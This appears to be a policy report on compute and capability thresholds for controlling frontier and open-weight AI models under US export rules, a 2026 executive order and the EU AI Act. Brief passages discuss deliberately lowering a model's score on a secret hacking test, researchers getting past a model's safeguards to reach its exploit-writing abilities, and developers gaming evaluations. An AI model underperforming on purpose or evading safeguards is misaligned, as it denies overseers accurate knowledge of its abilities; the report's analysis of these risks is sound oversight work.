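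The rule also had to cover modified versions of open models, since a company could download published weights, improve them and keep the result private. Such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was larger. The second amount was larger if that model had used more than 10^26 operations. If it had used 4 × 10^26, for example, a company could add up to 10^26 of its own. Like the rule's other limits, this one was based on the amount of compute and did not measure how much the extra training had improved the model.

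### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies never had to comply with the control on weights, although compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and its head told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime (Reed Smith, 2025).

The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, which left its status unclear. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce was such a rule, but that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review.

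In its first attempt to rescind the Diffusion Rule, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier notice had said the plan was to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed the removal on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its interim final rule effective that day, states that it formally rescinds the regulations and that BIS never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 was removed.

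Accounts differ on how much else BIS removed along with it. Gayed (2026), in an investment newsletter titled *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says that BIS repealed the entire rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed most of it but kept the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The law firm's account is more specific and is the better guide, though the two agree on weights. Gayed adds that BIS deleted the legal definition of model weights and the provision on models trained abroad.

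As a result, the US control list no longer has an entry for model weights, whatever their training compute. The Commerce Department can still act against a particular company's models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one such case, a June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

The November rule returned to controlling computers, again using a calculated performance figure. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The Nvidia H100, a common chip in AI data centres when BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, is rated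 at 15,832, so about 758 would reach the threshold.

The rule also counts linked data centres together if they work as a unified whole. This addresses the kind of evasion that undermined the MTOPS controls, in which buyers combined machines that were each below the threshold.

### How well compute tracks capability

Training compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it. When BIS was planning its reporting requirements, the technology policy think tank ITIF warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute thresholds could overlook high-performing models that used less compute, and recommended looking at performance instead.

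Two years later, a leading developer provided strong evidence for the objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of the models below that line had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

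Those models would not have needed a licence under 4E091 if the Diffusion Rule had been in force, although they were more capable than anything available when BIS wrote the rule. China's draft catalogue uses the same number and would have the same gap if it did not also have a test based on rank.

Efficiency gains can quickly make a compute threshold outdated. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 training operations to reach in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and less than 3 × 10^24 by January 2027. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its previous level every year.

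As training runs grow and more developers pass 10^26 operations, a regulator with limited staff has a reason to raise the threshold, and Gibson Dunn expected BIS to do so. Officials setting supercomputer thresholds only had to decide how far to raise them, but an AI regulator also has a reason to lower the threshold. A higher threshold would let more efficient models through, while a lower one would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

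Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can use large amounts of compute on experiments that find a better training method, then train the final model with little compute. A threshold for a single model would miss most of the compute used, so it may understate the resources behind a capable model.

Compute has practical advantages over a test score besides being available before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the compute used for notable models has grown faster than its price has fallen, making training much more expensive. A high threshold therefore mainly affects well-funded developers and spares universities and small firms. Like Heim and Koessler, the paper recommends compute as a first filter.

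Two auditors who have the same records of chips, running time and efficiency should get almost the same total for a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If 20,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they complete 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

They do need the records, however. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have usually been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could have wrongly concluded that a model needed a licence.

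### Published weights and the First Amendment

The exemption for open-weight models followed from a general principle of US export law. The regulations do not apply to most software and technology that the owner has "published", meaning made publicly available without limits on further distribution. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit is enough. The Diffusion Rule kept this principle for weights, and the AGORA text shows that its security guidelines for data centres specified that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

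BIS can narrow the exclusion, and it has done so for encryption. For years, people who published certain encryption source code had to send the government the code's web address. A similar duty for weights would be closer to China's registration requirement than to a licence. Requiring permission before publication would be a much larger step, and it could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

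The conflict depends on whether weights count as speech. If they do, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before the speech occurs), which American courts rarely accept. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the export licensing system for encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges could still consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

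This reasoning applies less clearly to weights than to source code. A programmer can learn a method by reading code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a rule on weights regulates a machine rather than its message. But researchers publish weights so that others can examine and build on their results, which is close to what the court protected in *Junger*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

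Earlier cases suggest what those protections would involve. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, requires a quick decision and prompt court review, and puts the burden of proof on the censor. *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), on march permits, requires "narrow, objective, and definite" standards. A line at 10^26 operations is definite, though a developer could object that it is a poor guide to danger. A fixed score on a named version of a test might also be definite enough. A rule that covered the "top ten" without saying which ranking counted would be much harder to defend, because the official who chose the ranking would also decide who could publish.

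Even if a licence requirement survived in court, it would not affect weights already published, or those that foreign developers publish beyond the reach of US law. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power could be one, because running a very large model for many users takes many chips, even though anyone can copy its weights.

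## US reviews in 2026: a classified cyber benchmark and an exemption for open weights

In 2026 the US government began selecting AI models for review based on their capabilities. The earlier control in entry 4E091, which was never enforced, used training compute as a proxy for capability. An executive order signed in June instead calls for a test of hacking ability and a threshold for choosing which models officials hope to examine before release. The test is classified, and submitting models is voluntary. According to press reports, open-weight models are exempt.

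### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

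The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both. Hogue-Spears takes it to mean that the director designates the models (*China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*).

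The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The choice of partners matters because the order is meant to give defenders a head start. A separate provision directs the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

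Passing the threshold creates no legal duty. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for publishing or releasing a model.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different method to impose a licence requirement. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could no longer give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

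Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that the company disabled both models for every customer because it could not block only foreign users at short notice.

The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

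The law firm Mayer Brown considers the department's use of these powers new in several ways. The letter appeared to control a model itself, whereas the Diffusion Rule had controlled weights. It also treated API access as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the technology or source code was not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The firm also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

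In a second letter on 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement, but only for Mythos 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the end of the controls on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned worldwide. Hogue-Spears calculates that the controls lasted 18 days.

The directive named two models but gave no score or other measure that other developers could use to judge whether their models might be next. It reportedly followed an American company's warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, gaining access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company was apparently Amazon and calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government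 made it without a formal testing process or agreed threshold.

A published threshold would have given Anthropic more notice, but it might not have caught this problem. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do. The warning was about whether ordinary users could get the model to use that ability, which depends on its safeguards. Someone can find a way around those safeguards without any change in the model's abilities.

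Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make its approach more predictable by publishing a control in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, once it has worked out which technical parameters make a model worrying. Every developer would then know which thresholds concern the government.

The directive also made it harder for companies to treat later requests as optional. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly on 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress disagrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes the directive as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

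The think tank also argues that the directive contradicted the June order. A legal contradiction is doubtful, because the order's disclaimer of a licensing power applies only to its own section and leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. In practice, a company that skips the voluntary review now knows the Commerce Department may act after launch.

### The framework companies saw in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went through it with staff from leading companies the next day but did not publish it, so the public accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

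The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the government wants to test only closed American models that benchmarks show to have state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Developers would submit these models voluntarily. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that a covered model must also pose a national security risk, and that the framework does not clearly define this risk or "state of the art".

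During the 30-day review, a model would stay in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release. Testing a near-final version helps in applying a capability threshold, because an early version could score below the threshold and the finished model above it. It also leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

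The phrase "state of the art" implies a relative threshold, although the June order would also let the NSA set a fixed score. Suppose the classified test has 100 hacking tasks and the best score rises from 60 to 90 in a year. A new model that solves 60 would no longer be state of the art, but it could still do everything that worried officials the year before.

Developers and officials could also disagree about which models are close enough to the best to count. Ramkumar's sources expected the definition to include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

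In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for review instead of setting a threshold for individual models. It argued that a system's abilities depend on its weights, the computing power it uses, and its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. The same weights might therefore fall below a cyber threshold with simple scaffolding but exceed it with better scaffolding. Selecting developers would have avoided this problem, but it could have missed a new company whose first model was very strong.

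### What is public about the threshold

The order describes the purpose of the threshold and names the official responsible. Most of the information a developer would need to apply the threshold is secret or has appeared only in press reports.

| Question | Publicly known | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability does the test measure? | Advanced cyber capability | The tasks and the scoring |
| Where is the threshold? | "State of the art", according to press reports | Any score, and how far below the best model it lies |
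| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | How the director weighs the results |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed American models, according to press reports | Any list of designated models |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | Who they are and how officials choose them |

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) reported on 13 October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the framework remained unpublished and that it was still unclear which models it covered.

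The open-weight exemption may not last. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Because the text is unpublished, a developer outside the programme might not find out if officials later changed it.

### NTIA's proposal to watch and act

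The policy of leaving open weights alone for now has a precedent in NTIA's 2024 report. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compared restricting open weights, monitoring them and actively promoting openness, and the agency's *Recommendations* chose monitoring. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future.

Monitoring meant collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds, and acting if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. For each risk, the government would keep at least one indicator, a threshold for that indicator, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its environment, or social, such as how many people use a system. Crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider acting but would not trigger automatic restrictions.

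One of the main indicators was the gap between open and closed models. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first breaks into a certain kind of network in January and an open-weight model does so in October, the runway is nine months, during which officials could test the ability, strengthen defences or restrict the weights.

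NTIA's recommendations called for the government to set these thresholds but gave no values for them. NTIA also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The 2026 order comes closest to carrying out the plan because it requires a threshold for one named risk. But it does not mention NTIA's indicators or set a level for the gap between open and closed models. If officials have set such levels, press accounts of the framework do not report them.

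The August framework also departs from NTIA's advice on testing. NTIA wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from testing, and the order makes the benchmark classified.

In another respect, the framework fits NTIA's thinking. The agency recommended testing the most advanced closed models partly because their abilities show what open-weight models will probably be able to do later. A review limited to closed models could therefore provide early warning about open ones. That would require someone to track how far open models lag behind closed ones and prepare a response before they catch up, but press accounts of the framework don't describe any such tracking or response.

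### The case for and against a secret test

Keeping the tasks secret makes it much harder for a developer to lower a model's score on purpose. A developer that knew all 100 tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact. Under a rule that gives high-scoring models more scrutiny, a government should worry more about scores that are too low than about contamination, the usual reason for keeping a benchmark secret. Contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions, mainly hurts the developer, because it could push a harmless model over the threshold. Secrecy does not stop a model from refusing or underperforming on hacking tasks in general, so testers would still have to remove its safeguards and look for deliberate underperformance.

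Another reason to keep a cyber test secret is that realistic tasks might reveal flaws that attackers could use, or show which methods the NSA knows. According to Mitchell, defenders of the decision not to publish the framework cite national security and note that the document is still changing.

Because the benchmark is classified, developers cannot run it themselves. A company might spend heavily on training a model and set a launch date without knowing whether officials will want 30 days with it first. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask about a model during development.

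Those answers also let developers estimate the threshold. Suppose a developer submits five versions of a model, each better at hacking than the last, and learns that only the fourth and fifth are covered. It then knows that the threshold lies between the third and fourth, and it can release the third without a review. Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of requests, but that would make it harder for developers to plan.

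Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether its tasks have become too easy to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, whether officials have moved the threshold, or whether they apply it equally to rival companies. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use this discretion to favour one company's model over a competitor's. Companies can legally refuse the review while it is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory for published weights, a secret standard would be hard to reconcile with the "definite" standards that American courts have required of permit systems affecting speech.

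The burden also falls unevenly on developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how officials previewed the framework to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations from the left and right argued that this could entrench the largest laboratories. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked them to publish its standards, requirements and structure.

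Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, drew a distinction similar to Mitchell's. He saw possible reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

This is a sensible place to divide public from secret information. A regulator could go further and publish the kinds of tasks, the tools and number of attempts a model gets, the passing score and the procedure for changing it, while keeping the tasks themselves classified. Developers would also need public practice tasks of similar difficulty, because they can't make much use of a passing score if they can't take the test. Independent experts with security clearances could check whether the secret tasks still worked and whether officials had treated companies alike.

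### Why exempt the weights that nobody can recall?

The framework exempts open-weight models, although a review before release is most useful for them because the developer can't switch off downloaded copies. When the government objected to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its June directive, Anthropic switched them off for everyone. If Anthropic had published their weights on 9 June, the same directive would have left every downloaded copy working. Axios reports that the framework also must not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

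A threshold at the state of the art would leave out weaker models anyway, so the exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model is strong enough to reach the threshold, which is when a review would matter most. This weakens one defence of the exemption, that open models are less capable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, note that open models did not yet match the most advanced American systems.

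The gap is also narrow. According to Hogue-Spears, no Chinese laboratory had released a model in Mythos's class by the summer, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored near the top on coding and agentic tasks in July.

Others point out that the framework could not have reached the strongest open models anyway, because many of them are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary programme depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington. This explains why officials did not try to include Moonshot or Alibaba, but it does not justify exempting an American developer such as Nvidia, which could take part.

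The better argument for exempting American developers is that a 30-day review would delay their models but not Chinese ones, and customers might choose the Chinese models instead. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models for this reason. How much the delays would hurt American competitiveness depends on how many models reach the threshold. If only one or two American open-weight models a year did so, a month's delay for each would be a small drawback compared with the benefit of testing weights that will stay in circulation.

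The exemption is also hard to apply before release, when every model's weights are still private. A developer might avoid the review by announcing that it will publish the weights, even if it first sells access to the model for several months. Officials would have to decide whether to classify a model as "open" based on the developer's plans or its current practice.

If the administration extends the programme to open weights, it will need to change the test as well as which models it covers. Reviewers can judge a closed model together with the safeguards and monitoring its developer will keep in place, but they would have to fine-tune an open-weight model for hacking before testing it.

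## The EU AI Act: when an open-weight model loses its exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from several of its duties unless their model is among the most capable. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training compute passes a threshold, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption with benchmark results. The Act does not require a licence to publish weights.

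### How a model enters the top class

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or the EU market. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this class.

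A model enters the systemic-risk category by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold is relative, but the definition does not specify how many models count as most advanced. Article 51 calls for an evaluation using "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any. Under the same article, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American and Chinese rules.

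The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and evaluations, and the model's reach among users. Designation lets the Commission add an efficient model that performs like the best ones but used far fewer than 10^25 operations.

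Such a model may be in the class even before the Commission acts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the extra duties apply from the moment a model has high-impact capabilities. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only compute triggers the duty to notify the Commission. An open-weight developer could therefore lose its exemption without its model crossing any published threshold.

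### What counts towards 10^25

Developers have to estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. For example, a company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a private model, then another 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a small one. It could publish the small model's weights without that model passing the threshold, even if the small model kept most of the large one's abilities.

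The guidelines also say that someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning takes far less compute, so a person who does this to a downloaded model will usually not take on those duties.

### What an open-weight developer loses

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish information about its architecture and use as well as the weights. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or if the developer charges for it.

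The table shows how the duties change for a developer whose model does qualify.

| Duty | Without systemic risk | With systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Required | Required |
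| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

The last row matters most. Writing documentation is a modest task for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but evaluating and reducing the risks of a model that strangers will modify is much harder.

The developer may still publish the weights. If the Commission later finds the risk unacceptable, its strongest remedy is a recall. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But a recall would not reach copies that people have already downloaded, so most of the protection for open-weight models has to come from what developers must do before release.

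### Arguing that a model is not among the best

When a developer notifies the Commission that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute, it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and in its guidelines the Commission asks for benchmark results as part of the evidence. If training has not finished, the developer can submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

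The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so good evidence of weak performance should count for more at 1.2 × 10^25 operations than at 8 × 10^25.

The guidelines treat safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, so developers cannot cite them as evidence that a model poses none. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

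The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, and a qualifying open-weight model becomes exempt again. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, as they might if the finished model scored much higher than forecast.

The guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, which can cause difficulties if the model is released much later. Suppose the best model today scores 70 on some index and a developer forecasts 72 for a model it will release next year. The forecast puts that model among the most advanced now, but the best score might be 85 by the time it is released.

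Models also fall behind after release. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class because of its compute, although the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to keep rising. An ageing open-weight model could therefore remain subject to the extra duties after many exempt models have overtaken it.

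### The Joint Research Centre's capability score

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to study better measures. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommended a single score calculated from several benchmarks. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

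They suggested six tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU;
- GPQA-diamond, on graduate-level science;
- MATH-level-5, on competition mathematics;
- HumanEval, on short programming problems;
- part of SWE-bench Verified, on repairing real software;
- part of MLE-bench, on building machine learning models.

A suitable benchmark had to be widely accepted, general, public and affordable, with a guideline maximum cost of about $1,000. It also could not be saturated. A benchmark counted as saturated if the top three models were within one percentage point of the maximum score.

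The worked example used the first four tests and 33 models. It combined the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case 69%. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

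The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached that score.

The results show that compute and benchmarks can classify open-weight models differently. The compute figures in the next table are estimates from each model's published size and amount of training data, using the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

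| Open-weight model | Training operations | Capability score | Above 10^25? | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

The compute threshold would have covered only the weakest of the three models. Meta could have used its benchmark results to argue that Llama should be removed from the class. DeepSeek had no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission would have had to notice its model and designate it.

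The choice of reference model matters even more than the formula. The study considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference by July 2025. Neither is among the 33 models, but a threshold of 2.79, the score of o1's preview version, would have covered only two models, both from OpenAI. The study recommends placing the threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest, so officials would have to decide which models were the most advanced before they could set it.

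### How stable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether small changes would alter the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, which means about 9 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. Removing one of the four benchmarks changed the order of 18 to 23 pairs, depending on which one.

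The study describes this as robust enough for practical purposes. It is robust enough to describe the field as a whole, but a legal threshold also has to classify the models closest to it reliably. Mistral Large scored 0.05 less than GPT-4o, a gap that about three more correct answers to GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have closed.

Measurement errors can be much larger than this. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, finished 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The study acknowledges the fault and presents its results only as a proof of concept. A regulator that made the same mistake would leave a powerful open-weight model exempt, and the developer would have no reason to challenge the result.

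The benchmarks were also ageing when the study came out in October 2025. The study acknowledges that MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated and that HumanEval might already be. The formal definition of saturation would not have removed HumanEval, even though the best three models in the example scored 97%, 95% and 94% on it. The study recommends reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months, and lets the regulator lower a test's effective maximum if some of its questions are faulty.

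The companion study *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability benchmarks. Another companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes testing four broad cognitive abilities to determine whether a model is general-purpose, but it sets no numerical threshold.

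### Similar models under the Code of Practice

Benchmarks have a more immediate use in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code sets fewer requirements for the developer of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that developer does not have to appoint independent evaluators. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer does not have to publish summaries of its safety reports either.

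To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. It must also have no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. This comparison is easier than ranking a model against all others worldwide, because one developer can run the same tests on both models under the same conditions.

Saturation is a serious problem for this test. If an earlier model and a much stronger successor both score 97% on a benchmark, they will look equally capable, and the developer could skip outside evaluation for the model that needs it more. Equal scores also should not make an open-weight model "similarly safe" to a closed one, since publishing the weights removes the developer's control over the model's safeguards.

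The Code also has a relative threshold for security. Developers do not have to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. The American Diffusion Rule made a similar exception but compared models by training compute instead of capability.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people.

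The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but in the official text of 27 July, Article 51 still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and names no benchmark. Technical standards will not provide one soon, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement with requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports that the office expected them to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk. The compute part of that check is a calculation, but there is still no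 official test for capability.

### How well the two measures work together

Using compute as the trigger gives developers early notice and keeps the legal position stable, since a rival's release does not move a model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The approach is weaker for models below the threshold, because the developer has to judge whether a model's capabilities match those of the best models. Two careful assessors could easily disagree, since a cutoff at GPT-4o's score covers nine of the study's models and one at o1-preview's score covers only two.

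Manipulating results is harder for models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer might deliberately get poor results by giving an AI agent bad tools, but the Commission can compare them with its own tests and the model's training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues would use the regulator's result if the regulator got much better performance with the same method. They also expect low scores to damage a company's reputation. That deterrent is weaker if the company can submit one set of results to the Commission and advertise another, although a careful regulator would check both. Below 10^25 FLOP, a developer has less need to manipulate results because it does not have to submit scores.

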